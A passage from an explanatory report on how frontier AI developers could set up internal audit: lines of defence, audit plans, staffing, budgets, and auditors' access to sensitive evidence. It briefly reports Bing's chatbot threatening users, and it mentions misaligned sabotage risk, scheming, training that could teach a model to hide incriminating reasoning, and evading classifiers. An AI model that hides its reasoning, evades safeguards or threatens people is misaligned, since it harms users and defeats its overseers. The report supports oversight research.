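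OpenAI also has a Preparedness team, which Schuett named in 2023 as an exception to the lack of dedicated risk managers at smaller labs. He noted later that it dealt only with catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it was not a risk department for the whole company. The team would be doing first-line work if it ran a capability test for a product team, and second-line work if it criticised how the product team ran its own test.

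Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first line or the second. The role seems to belong to both, because the officer approves some decisions and also monitors whether the company follows its policy. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The IIA allows one person to hold both kinds of role, but this officer both approves releases and receives staff reports that the company has broken the policy. Anthropic partly deals with this by sending reports about the officer's conduct to at least one board member.

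None of this makes the officer independent of management. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors, is more independent of the executives, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

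Google DeepMind has become harder to map onto the three lines. An earlier version of its framework listed its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google compliance council as bodies that might approve plans for dealing with risks. The April 2026 version refers instead to "the appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

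Meta is the only developer in the table that uses the model's language. It says that its board oversees compliance and ensures accountability "across all lines of defense". An internal governance function also periodically reviews Meta's risk management. This could be second-line or third-line work, depending on whether the function's head reports to an executive or to the board, but the Future of Life Institute found no description of an audit function in Meta's framework.

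### A critic inside the research organisation

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team comes closer to an auditor's work than any of these bodies. Its task is to show by experiment how the company's alignment strategies could fail, and Schuett mentions it as a possible template for auditors with technical skills. In 2025 it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models.

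The report estimated the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning harmful actions the model takes against its developers' intentions. Anthropic (2025) asked its stress-testing team for an internal review and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an external one. Anthropic called the exercise a pilot for a possible accountability process. The company's scaling policy did not depend on the report, because Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 fell below the relevant capability threshold.

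In a talk called *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said that the stress-testing team had all the information that the report's authors had. The team checked their facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disputed some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low. The authors largely accepted this review and a second one, without endorsing every concern, and Anthropic published both beside the report.

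Internal audit should involve a careful check against evidence, wide access and a written result, but it must also be independent, and the IIA's rules on independence concern who controls the reviewer. Suppose an internal critic reports to the research executive responsible for the work under review. The executive can set the critic's pay, move the critic to other work, and decline to request another review. However severe the criticism, this is second-line work, and it may be first-line work if the critic's experiments are part of the company's own safety research.

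The origin of the 2025 review also suggests that it belongs to the second line. Anthropic requested it for a report that its own staff were writing, and the report team chose to publish before settling all its disagreements with the reviewers. An internal auditor would have taken the subject from a plan approved by the board, and would have reported to the audit committee whether or not the team wanted a review. The stress-testing team also examined only the case for one model's safety, whereas an internal audit of governance would examine how Anthropic produces and uses such cases.

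To become internal audit, the team would need a new reporting line, and the board would have to approve its plan and budget and control the appointment of its leader. The team would also have to stop reviewing research it had recently helped produce. Anthropic might then miss some technical faults, because critics who work among researchers probably notice faults that a more distant auditor would not. It could instead keep the team where it is and have auditors check whether the critics get the files they request and whether anyone acts on their findings.

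Anthropic has continued the reviews. For its 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic let the stress-testing team read the passages it withheld from the public. METR also received a draft of the team's review (METR, 2026). This time the report was part of Anthropic's compliance with its scaling policy, so the review mattered more in practice than the pilot had.

### Whether any developer has a third line

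Schuett wrote in the 2024 version of his second paper that frontier developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He relied on public information and acknowledged that some companies might use other names for these. The only earlier study he knew of that mentioned internal audit at such companies was a 2023 expert survey he conducted with colleagues, which covered it as one practice among many.

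Part of that picture is now out of date, since OpenAI has a board committee with power over safety decisions. Internal audit has changed less. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They gave separate scores for the involvement of internal audit and for the use of outside auditors or reviewers:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit and review |
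|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver also scored zero for internal audit. Even the companies that scored higher made fairly limited commitments. Microsoft's framework falls under its ordinary corporate governance, which includes independent internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine AI risks and safeguards or only compliance with procedure. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, promises internal audits to check whether it follows its policy, but these would not show whether the policy works. Anthropic mentions independent validation and internal compliance reviews but does not name an audit function.

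In an earlier set of scores, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July of that year, Anthropic received the same 25%, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received 0%. The later 10% for Google DeepMind and xAI represents little progress, because Google DeepMind had referred to governance reviews without naming a reviewer, and xAI had promised to check its own compliance.

In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, and no mention of one in xAI's. OpenAI provides for regular outside audits of its security. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good. Neither is an internal audit function, because outsiders carry out both. *How frontier AI companies could implement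 an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) likewise found little evidence that anyone gives assurance on company-wide governance or on compliance with safety frameworks, although the EU's code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility for assurance.

These ratings measure what companies publish about managing AI risk, and a company can have auditors without mentioning them in its safety framework. Schuett found that the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function, and cited documents from Microsoft and from Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. A low score for Meta or Google DeepMind therefore means that the company has made no clear public commitment to have internal auditors examine its most dangerous models, even though its corporate group seems to have auditors.

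OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no long-established audit department of that kind, and the frameworks do not make clear whether they have a third line at all. Anthropic's position may have changed since June. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, registered shares for a planned public sale. A company about to go public has good financial reasons to hire internal auditors, but they could spend all their time on revenue and expenses and never review a model release.

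## What the audits would cover, who would do them and who sets the budget

Whether a developer's internal auditors ever examine a model release depends on the audit plan, the board-approved schedule of their work for the next year or so. Schuett argued that AI developers need internal audit, but left open how they should set it up and what the auditors would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues took up those questions in December 2025. They begin with a list of risks and end with a short schedule that gives the number of working days for each audit. Neither paper uses those days to work out how many staff would be needed or what they would cost.

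### From a risk to an audit plan

Gomez and colleagues favour risk-based auditing, in which auditors spend most of their time where a serious risk remains despite the company's controls. Some audit departments instead work through every part of a company in rotation.

The audits would start from a risk register, which lists risks and scores each one by how likely and how harmful it is. Gomez and colleagues made up an example for an AI developer, with five entries. Three score 15: outsiders use a model's hacking ability in a catastrophic cyberattack, a foreign state steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a model helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The risk that the company's own tests miss a dangerous capability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8.

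The auditors then trace how each risk could turn into harm. Before a cyberattack, for example, the company might fail to notice that its new model is good at hacking. Its filters might let dangerous answers through, its monitoring might overlook the attacker's account, and its response team might take too long to close it. Each control that could stop the attack is an "auditable unit". Gomez and colleagues list five for this risk: the capability tests, the safety classifiers (software that screens for harmful answers and blocks them), monitoring after release, incident response, and the process for deciding on a release. A unit can guard against several risks, since a good response team is useful against thieves as well as attackers.

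The chief audit executive chooses among these units, estimates the days each audit would need and takes the resulting plan to the board or a committee acting for it. The three audits in the sample plan cover the capability tests (100 days in the first quarter), the classifiers (100 days in the second) and incident response (80 days in the third).

This plan is only a sample, but its gaps show how much depends on the choice of units. It includes no audit of release decisions or of the security of the weights, although theft has the same top score as a cyberattack. A board that approved such a plan would learn a good deal about two safeguards and the response team, but not whether executives follow the company's own rules when they release a model. Directors should probably also ask to see the audits that were left out.

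The scores need checking too, because auditors take them partly from the second line, the risk department. If that department underrates theft, internal audit may never look at it, and nobody will discover the mistake. The auditors can guard against this by comparing the scores with past incidents and near misses.

### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues sort audits by whether they examine the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. They compare the three types by cost, friction (the delay and disruption for people who build and release models), and how quickly the findings go out of date. The questions in this table are examples.

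| What auditors examine | Example of a question | Cost | Friction | Findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the company's tests detect a model's hacking ability? | High | High | Quickly |
| Systems | Would monitoring catch a customer who uses the model to attack a hospital? | Medium | Medium | At a medium rate |
| Governance | Did the right person approve the release, with the right information? | Low | Low | Slowly |
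| All three | Do the safeguards and decisions fit the real level of danger? | High | Medium | Slowly |

Audits of the model examine the source of the danger most directly. They are expensive because they need AI safety specialists, secure access to the model and equipment for repeated testing. Their findings go out of date as people invent new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They can also delay a release, although many developers already include outside testing in their release process, which reduces the extra disruption. Even a perfect audit of the model's behaviour would not show the board whether a thief could copy the weights.

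System audits cover areas including access to unreleased models, monitoring for misuse and the response to incidents. Auditors have examined computer systems for decades, so an AI developer could borrow established methods and hire people who know them. Gomez and colleagues give an example of what such an audit might find. The company's logs keep too little of each conversation for a proper investigation, because a routine deletion schedule removes the important data before investigators can look at it. The remedy is to keep flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. An auditor could find this fault without knowing how to train a model. A system audit can establish whether the company would notice jailbreaks and respond to them, but not how often they succeed.

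Governance audits rely mostly on interviews, documents and walking through a process with the people who run it. They are the cheapest and interrupt the fewest engineers, but their conclusions may not match what is happening in the company's systems. Gomez and colleagues use the credit-reporting company Equifax as their example. Before its 2017 data breach, Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, and auditors who read only the policies might have been satisfied. But it had also left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

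An AI developer could repeat this mistake for understandable reasons, because governance audits look like the best value in the table to a company with a small audit budget and impatient engineers. The board would then hear every year that the right committee had met and the right officer had signed, while nobody had tested the classifiers. Gomez and colleagues recommend covering all three areas over time, and auditors can use the same evidence in more than one area. For example, test logs help show whether a model is dangerous and whether the person who approved its release saw the full results.

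The ratings are Gomez and colleagues' judgements, which they did not test at any company. The claim that governance findings stay current looks doubtful for AI developers. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its staff to 1,300 by 2025. By September 2026 it had about 5,300. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework no longer names the councils that an earlier version listed. An audit of decision-making roles at these companies could go out of date almost as fast as an audit of a classifier.

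### What 280 audit days amount to

The three audits in the sample plan add up to 280 days. Audit departments normally count each auditor's working days separately, so two people who spend a week on an audit use ten days. A year has about 260 weekdays, and holidays, illness, training and meetings take up some of them. If an auditor has 200 days left for audits, the plan needs 280 ÷ 200 = 1.4 auditors. With 180 days it needs about 1.6, and with 220 about 1.3.

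One or two auditors is a small team for a company whose models might help someone build a weapon. The sample plan covers only three of the five units for a single risk. It leaves out updating the risk register, writing the annual plan, preparing papers for the board and checking that managers have fixed the faults. It also sets aside no time for unplanned reviews when incidents call for them.

The table below gives a rough, extended estimate based on assumed allowances. It allows 80 days for each of the two missing units, adds a quarter for planning, follow-up and unplanned work, and then does the same for all five risks in the register.

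| Work covered | Auditor days | Auditors, at 200 days each |
|---|---|---|
| Three audits in the sample plan | 280 | 1.4 |
| All five units for the cyberattack risk | 440 | 2.2 |
| The same, with planning, follow-up and unplanned work | 550 | 2.8 |
| Five risks on the same scale, with no shared units | 2,750 | 13.8 |

The last row's estimate is too high for the five risks, because one audit of incident response would cover several of them. A realistic team might therefore have between three and 14 people, not counting any auditors who check the company's accounts. At Anthropic's size in September 2026, 14 auditors would be about one employee in 380.

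A leading developer could probably afford the salaries for a team of that size, but finding the people is harder. Of the 280 days in the sample, 200 go to audits of models and their safeguards, which need the scarcest skills.

The calculation counts only audit days, so it also leaves out computing power. An auditor who wants to repeat a capability test must run the model many times, and may need more computing power than the rest of the audit department uses in a year.

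### How often to audit when a new model arrives every month

A company has to decide how often to revise the audit plan and how often to audit each item on it. Revising the plan takes little beyond the chief audit executive's time. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues regard periodic updates during the year as the minimum for an AI developer. They point out that Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. A plan that the board approved in August and left unchanged would have relied on outdated information about the threat.

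Audits themselves cost more. Auditors usually examine high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every two or three years. An annual audit is predictable and affordable, but a fault that appears just after the auditors leave can last for most of a year. Gomez and colleagues think this schedule suits governance and the more stable systems.

Quarterly or half-yearly audits shorten that gap. They are rare even in dangerous industries, because an audit can take several weeks and the same engineers have to answer the questions every time. Gomez and colleagues would keep them for areas where something has gone wrong, or where a model has crossed a threshold in the safety framework. The auditors could then check more than once that a repair still worked.

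Continuous auditing uses software to test controls all the time. A program could, for instance, check each day who opened the weights and tell an auditor about anyone who didn't have permission. Once it is running, engineers get fewer requests for evidence. But it costs a lot to build, it collects sensitive data in one place, and somebody has to audit the program. It also works best for questions with a clear answer. Software can check whether a sign-off exists more easily than whether the person who signed had read the report.

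Auditors can do an ad hoc review when a problem arises suddenly. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance. They estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart on average. At that pace, auditors could start on the day of one release, finish within eight weeks, and leave the company nearly two months to fix any faults before the next release.

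That margin has since disappeared. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, a newsletter article, measured the gaps between the flagship models of several companies up to mid-July 2026:

| Average days between flagship releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |

The figure of 110 days fits 2024 well, but it was already about twice too long when Gomez and colleagues published it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 six weeks later, on 28 May. Even the fastest rapid review takes six weeks, so one that began when Opus 4.7 was released would have ended the day Opus 4.8 came out.

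The comparison overstates the problem a little, because companies now release smaller improvements more often. Segreto thinks this accounts for part of the drop. Two models released a month apart may be similar enough that most findings about one still apply to the other.

Auditors can also audit the process that produces the releases instead of examining every model. A bank's auditors don't check every loan, and an AI developer's auditors could likewise take three or four of the year's releases and check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, reported them accurately and got the required approvals. Frequent releases help because a company that releases a model every month gives its auditors twelve decisions a year to examine, enough to show a pattern, rather than the single decision they would get from an annual release.

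Sampling works badly when a model is much more capable than the last one, because the whole danger may lie in that release. Crossing a threshold should therefore trigger a review, before the release if possible, even if there is time for only limited assurance. More staff would speed up the review, since four auditors could finish an audit of 100 person-days in five weeks instead of the ten it would take two, as long as they can divide the work.

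### Who proposes the budget and who can cut it

The chief audit executive proposes the budget and the board approves it. The chief audit executive must also tell the board about any significant revision, so executives should not be able to cut the budget mid-year without the board knowing.

Standard 8.2 sets no minimum budget, so a company still has to work out how much to spend. IIA-Australia's *Resourcing the Internal Audit Function*, a white paper for audit committees, says that no simple formula exists and suggests combining several techniques. The IIA suggests comparing internal audit's current resources with those its plan would need, and listing the costs and benefits of ways to close the gap. A company that has never had auditors review AI has no previous budget to start from, so the audit plan is probably its best guide.

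The plan also helps directors to see the effect of a cut. If the finance department wants to cut the sample plan's 280 days by 20%, the auditors lose 56 days. After the two longer audits they have 24 days left, too few for the 80-day audit of incident response. Directors can then argue over whether to accept the risk of skipping that audit this year, instead of treating a 20% cut as ordinary thrift. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, the IIA's guidance suggests showing the board which audits internal audit would do next if it had more money. For the sample plan, these could be weight security and release decisions.

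The board decides on such a cut, but management could get the same result by freezing hiring across the company or capping salaries below what any qualified candidate would accept. Either would leave the audit team unable to hire, even with its budget intact.

The AI proposals cover little of this. Schuett wants auditors to have enough time and support from senior executives. Gomez and colleagues rate costs as high, medium or low and mention that model audits need their own testing equipment. Neither paper suggests a budget or discusses who should set it, although the EU's code of practice includes a general duty on resources.

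Computing power is the most important omission. Inside an AI developer, research and product teams compete for the same chips, and an executive usually has to divide them up. A board could approve a generous salary budget and still leave its auditors dependent on the research lead for the chips they need to repeat that lead's tests. Even without any ill will, the research lead might make them wait until after the launch. One solution is for the audit plan to state how much computing power each audit needs, so that the board approves it along with the working days. Auditors can also use less computing power by reading the logs of tests the company has already run and repeating only the few tests on which a release decision depended.

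Pay is a similar problem. Someone who can find flaws in a capability test could probably earn a researcher's salary designing such tests. If the company pays its auditors on the same scale as its accounts department, it will struggle to hire these people or will lose them to the teams they audit. AI companies often compete for staff by offering shares, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, notes that many experts in the field already own some. An auditor whose savings depend on the company's share price has a financial interest in a smooth launch. Offering auditors more cash instead of shares would avoid this conflict, but few developers may want to justify the difference to their researchers.

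### Employees, contractors or both

A company can employ its internal auditors, hire a firm to do all the work, or keep a small team of its own and bring in specialists. The last arrangement is called co-sourcing. The IIA's Standards apply in every case, and the board remains responsible for overseeing the function even if an outside firm supplies its head. Gomez and colleagues rate the options as follows:

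| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and credibility | Medium | High | High |
| Access to expertise | Medium | High | Medium |
| Protection of information | High | Medium | Low |
| Cost and flexibility | Medium | High | Medium |

Auditors employed by the company know how it works and can track a fix from one year to the next. Sensitive material also stays under the company's own security. But outsiders may doubt that these auditors can judge their own employer impartially, even if they report to the board.

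An outsourced team can start quickly with methods it has used elsewhere, and it can compare the company with others. But it will usually know less about how the safeguards work in practice, and the company has to share more of its secrets. It is also less independent if its firm sells consulting to the executives, because the firm then has a reason to stay on good terms with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit firms keep consulting strictly separate from auditing and avoid relying on any single client for much of their revenue. Avoiding that reliance would be difficult for a specialist firm, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, but the paper suggests that firms could reduce it by also working for other companies.

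Co-sourcing compares best in the table. An employee leads the function, owns the plan and reports to the board, and outside specialists join the audits that need them. This takes more coordination, and if nobody has settled who owns a finding, each side may assume the other is following it up. The table has no row for these drawbacks, so it makes co-sourcing look somewhat better than it is. Gomez and colleagues still make a good case for employing the chief audit executive directly, because that person can bring in different specialists as the company's models change.

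A company can change who does its internal audits over time. Monzo, a British bank that operates through a mobile app, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house. An AI developer without an audit department could follow the same route and begin its first audits while it recruits. However, a new bank can hire firms that have audited banks for decades, and no firm has comparable experience with frontier AI. The developer might therefore outsource its early governance and system audits, which rely on familiar skills, and take more care over who audits the models.

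### People who know both AI and auditing

Few people know both internal auditing and frontier AI, because internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance and frontier AI is new. Schuett suggests that companies train some professional auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. A former bank auditor will know how much evidence a conclusion needs but may accept a badly designed capability test. A former AI researcher may spot the test's flaws but fail to record the evidence, or may argue with the team about the result instead of reporting it.

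Even a team with both kinds of people would have no settled method to follow because, as Schuett notes, nobody has yet developed an internal audit methodology for frontier AI. Writing one is difficult while companies still disagree about good safety practice, and the methodology might soon be out of date. Auditors could begin with the promises in the company's own safety framework, which at least give them something definite to check.

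AI tools can make up for some of the shortage. Schuett mentions that auditors in other companies already use AI, and software could read far more test logs than a team of three. At an AI developer, the obvious tool would be the company's own model. If auditors used it to examine evidence about the same model or a closely related one, they would first have to check whether it reported problems reliably.

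The quickest way to get technical skill is to recruit from the company's safety teams, with a cooling-off period during which recruits may not audit their old work. The IIA's rule on objectivity sets this period at 12 months, which is long enough for ten or more new models at 2026 release rates. By then, the knowledge of someone who designed a classifier would be out of date, yet the company might still be using much of their design. For AI, it would make more sense to consider how much of the person's work is still in use than to rely on elapsed time alone.

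Meanwhile, an engineer recruited from the classifier team could audit weight security or incident response from the first week, and an outside specialist could audit the classifiers. This is a practical argument for co-sourcing, because a team of three loses a third of its people on any subject that one of them may not audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for staff who move between audit organisations and the companies they audit. The same conflict of interest arises inside a company if an auditor hopes to join the research team. The IIA also allows "guest auditors", who may come from other departments for a single audit. They are a cheap source of expertise, but they return to their old managers afterwards. They should therefore explain the technical evidence and leave the conclusions to permanent auditors.

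### Whether audits would slow development too much

Schuett acknowledges that researchers and executives may find auditors distracting and bureaucratic. Some will resist because they fear that an audit will expose flaws in their work, especially if they could be personally liable for them. And if auditors find a serious flaw in a test shortly before a launch, the company may have to delay the launch to repeat the test.

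Competition makes this objection stronger than it was when Schuett wrote. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. At its average pace in the first half of 2026, it would release about five flagship models in six months. Segreto argues that no company can risk moving more slowly than its rivals, because customers quickly leave a company that falls behind.

Schuett replies that such delays would be good for society and might also spare the company the harm of a rushed release. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Microsoft got bad press when its Bing chatbot gave users bizarre answers and threatened some of them.

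These cases show that haste can hurt a company, but not that internal audit would have helped. Bard's mistakes came in a product demonstration, which none of the audits in the sample plan would have covered. A fall in the share price also has to be weighed against the customers a company may lose for good by waiting. Schuett's reply is much stronger when applied to society, which would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model and gains little from having it a month earlier. Schuett himself does not want to rely on companies adopting internal audit voluntarily.

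Gomez and colleagues worry instead that audits burden safety staff as well as product teams. Each audit requires staff to give interviews, supply documents and track repairs, and this work often falls to the people who run the capability tests. If auditors, the risk department and outside testers all ask the same team for the same logs, the team has less time to make models safe. Schuett recommends that these groups share their results, use the same terms and thresholds, and combine their reports where they can. The chief audit executive can also schedule governance and system audits away from major launches, because these audits seldom delay a release.

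Better scheduling reduces the everyday disruption but not the delay that follows when auditors find a serious fault in the last week before a launch. The company can avoid that delay only by releasing the model anyway. Schuett expects executives to press auditors to hurry, and a hurried audit is less likely to find such a fault.

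## What reviewers are allowed to see

Auditors with plenty of time can still miss a serious fault if the company does not show them the evidence. Under the IIA's Standards, auditors should have unrestricted access to data, records, people and property. A leak from a bank's audit department might expose customers' accounts, but a leak at a frontier AI developer could do much more harm. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and someone who learned how its classifiers work could plan how to evade them. Giving more auditors access also gives foreign governments more people to hack or bribe.

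Gomez and colleagues take the rule to cover all the information that auditors need for their work, so the conflict is a little smaller than it looks. On that reading, executives may not withhold relevant records, but nobody has to give each auditor a copy of the weights. Some audits do need dangerous material, though, and the company then has to decide how auditors will view it and who can refuse them access.

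### Four kinds of information

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence outside reviewers could use into four kinds. Gomez and colleagues apply the same categories to internal audit.

| Kind | Examples | Audits that need it most | What auditors can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Governance, and the planning of every audit | Who is responsible for a decision |
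| Procedural | Test plans, system documentation, approval emails | Systems | Whether the company designed its controls well |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, staff messages | Governance and systems | Whether people do what the procedures require |
| Technical | Test results, logs, monitoring tools, weights | Models and systems | Whether safeguards work on the real system |

Structural information is easy to provide and fairly safe to share, because senior staff can answer most requests by sending documents and reviewers need no access to live systems. Gomez and colleagues think auditors should have all of it. Most of it records how the company intends to govern itself, so a review that used nothing else would probably end in generic advice. Unredacted board minutes can be more revealing, because auditors can check them for a release that went ahead while a safety objection was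 still open.

The two papers differ on how sensitive procedural information is. Homewood and colleagues give a low confidentiality rating to documents that describe a process. Gomez and colleagues warn that an attacker who understood a safeguard could design a way around it. That warning is fair for a document that explains how a classifier screens answers, but an attacker would gain little from knowing who approves a release. A company could restrict documents about its safeguards and leave its approval rules on the ordinary intranet.

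Operational information is about what people do when they are busy. Reviewers can interview staff, sit in on meetings, or do a walkthrough, in which they follow one task from start to finish. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or stand to gain if the release goes ahead. Staff who know that reviewers read their messages may also move awkward discussions to channels that leave no record. It helps to interview staff privately, survey them anonymously, and compare what they say with the logs.

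Gomez and colleagues use Boeing's 737 MAX to show what auditors miss without this kind of evidence. They write that Boeing had documented procedures, that audits found systematic failures to follow them, and that these failures contributed to fatal incidents. This seems to mix up two problems. The fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, involved flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration page that Gomez and colleagues cite is about the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight and nobody died.

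The 2024 incident is the better example of a gap between procedure and practice. Workers at the factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and the aircraft left without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Boeing's procedures required a record of such work, but investigators found none. An auditor who only read the procedures could have concluded that the control was sound. Asking mechanics how they recorded such jobs, or following one job through the factory, would have given the auditor a better chance of noticing the problem.

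Technical information gives the strongest evidence about models and systems, and it includes the most dangerous material. Homewood and colleagues include ordinary access to a released model in this category and rate it as public, but they rate logs, test results and monitoring tools as highly confidential. Auditors can learn important things about a model's weights without reading them. For example, Gomez and colleagues suggest checking that the model the company tested for safety is the one it released. An auditor could do this by comparing the two files' cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Studying the inside of a model is harder to do safely, and Homewood and colleagues think it will need better privacy-preserving technology.

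### How a missing log weakens the conclusion

In the release discussed earlier, a model completed 9 of 20 simulated break-ins, and the testing software crashed in three of the failures. The board asks internal audit whether the company followed its safety framework. The auditors learn from structural information that the chief executive makes the release decision. They find the rule for counting crashed runs in the test plan, which is procedural information. They interview the risk team to learn whether its members knew about the crashes before the release. The logs, which are technical information, show which runs crashed and whether anyone rescored them after seeing the first result.

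With all of this, the auditors could give reasonable assurance that the company followed its process, or list the steps it skipped. Suppose the head of research withholds the logs. The auditors still have the research team's report and the interviews, but much of that evidence comes from the people whose work they are checking, so they might give only limited assurance. Auditors usually word such a conclusion negatively, so they would write that they had found no sign of rescoring, but they could not tell the board that nobody had done it.

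The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which compares its old and new rules, says the choice between limited and reasonable assurance depends on the "nature, timing, and extent of procedures performed". A busy director could easily miss the difference in wording, so the audit report should state what the auditors asked for, what they did not get, and which conclusion is weaker as a result.

Auditors cannot always fall back on limited assurance. Assurance means comparing something with established criteria. If the head of research withheld the test plan too, the auditors would have no rule to compare the count with, and they should decline to give any assurance on that point.

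### Tiers, clean rooms and timed sessions

Gomez and colleagues propose three safeguards that a company could combine to protect sensitive material. They draw on practice in other fields and did not test the full set at an AI developer.

The company divides its auditors into tiers so that each person sees only what their task requires. Generalist auditors have read-only access to policies, governance documents, and personnel and finance records on the company's normal systems. Technical evaluators may also see dangerous-capability tests, security investigations, red-team logs and, if necessary, the model weights. The tiers are modeled on the US Federal Reserve's rules on confidential supervisory information, which restrict access by role and purpose. A team of three auditors might have only one person in the technical tier, and nobody else could check that person's work.

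The technical evaluators read in a clean room, usually a remote desktop that has no connection to outside networks and can reach only approved model interfaces. The company disables copying, external drives and screen capture. To see the most dangerous items, such as the encryption keys that protect the weights, evaluators have to visit a secure room at the company's headquarters. The system records everything evaluators do except the passwords they type.

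Finally, the company limits how long the access lasts and how many queries the evaluator can send. A thief who wanted to copy a model's behaviour would need very many answers, while an auditor can often work from a sample. A tight limit can still cause an audit to miss rare failures. If a classifier lets through one in 10,000 dangerous requests, an auditor who tries 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. With 30,000 attempts, the chance rises to about 95%.

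Clean rooms also create problems for independence. A manager could use the record of an auditor's activity to work out what the auditor suspects, so the record should go to somebody outside the team under review. If the security department runs the clean room, another department needs to keep the record when auditors examine security. Someone must also check the auditor's notes for secrets before the notes leave the room, and a manager with that job could remove an embarrassing finding along with the secrets. One solution is to let directors read the unedited notes inside the clean room.

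Gomez and colleagues recommend supervision when auditors review staff messages, but do not say who should supervise. The supervisor should not be anyone who wrote the messages, or their manager.

### What METR and Apollo saw in 2025

No frontier AI developer seems to have published an internal audit of its safety measures, so the best evidence about access comes from outside reviewers. One of the fullest accounts is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave a small team at METR unredacted drafts of the report and the internal critics' review. The team also saw sample data from alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a capability threshold.

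METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. For example, it asked whether any training had silently reduced the model's measured ability in a dangerous area. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, which is a good reason for auditors to ask for the evidence behind a manager's signed statement.

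Anthropic shared estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, but METR could not verify them directly. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts agreed, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is limited evidence about what happens across a company. Gomez and colleagues present this review as a model for the use of operational information, although such information was probably the weakest part of METR's evidence.

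METR (2025) also reviewed OpenAI's testing method for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI's researchers had trained models to do harmful tasks to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. METR received a draft paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and results and transcripts from tests on another model, o4-mini. Gomez and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that METR reviewed only procedural documents. The scope was still narrow, because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

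METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework treats it as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them. METR could therefore judge whether the tests were thorough, but not whether the results had crossed those thresholds. The thresholds would be among the first documents an internal auditor would request to check compliance with the framework.

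Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had a different kind of access. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI let it read internal reasoning traces from o3 and o4-mini while it studied scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI limited how long Apollo had access and how quickly it could send queries. Gomez and colleagues do not give the limits, so it is hard to know how much they restricted the evidence Apollo could gather. The case suggests that a company can show reviewers sensitive reasoning without handing over the model that produced it.

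### Reviews in 2026

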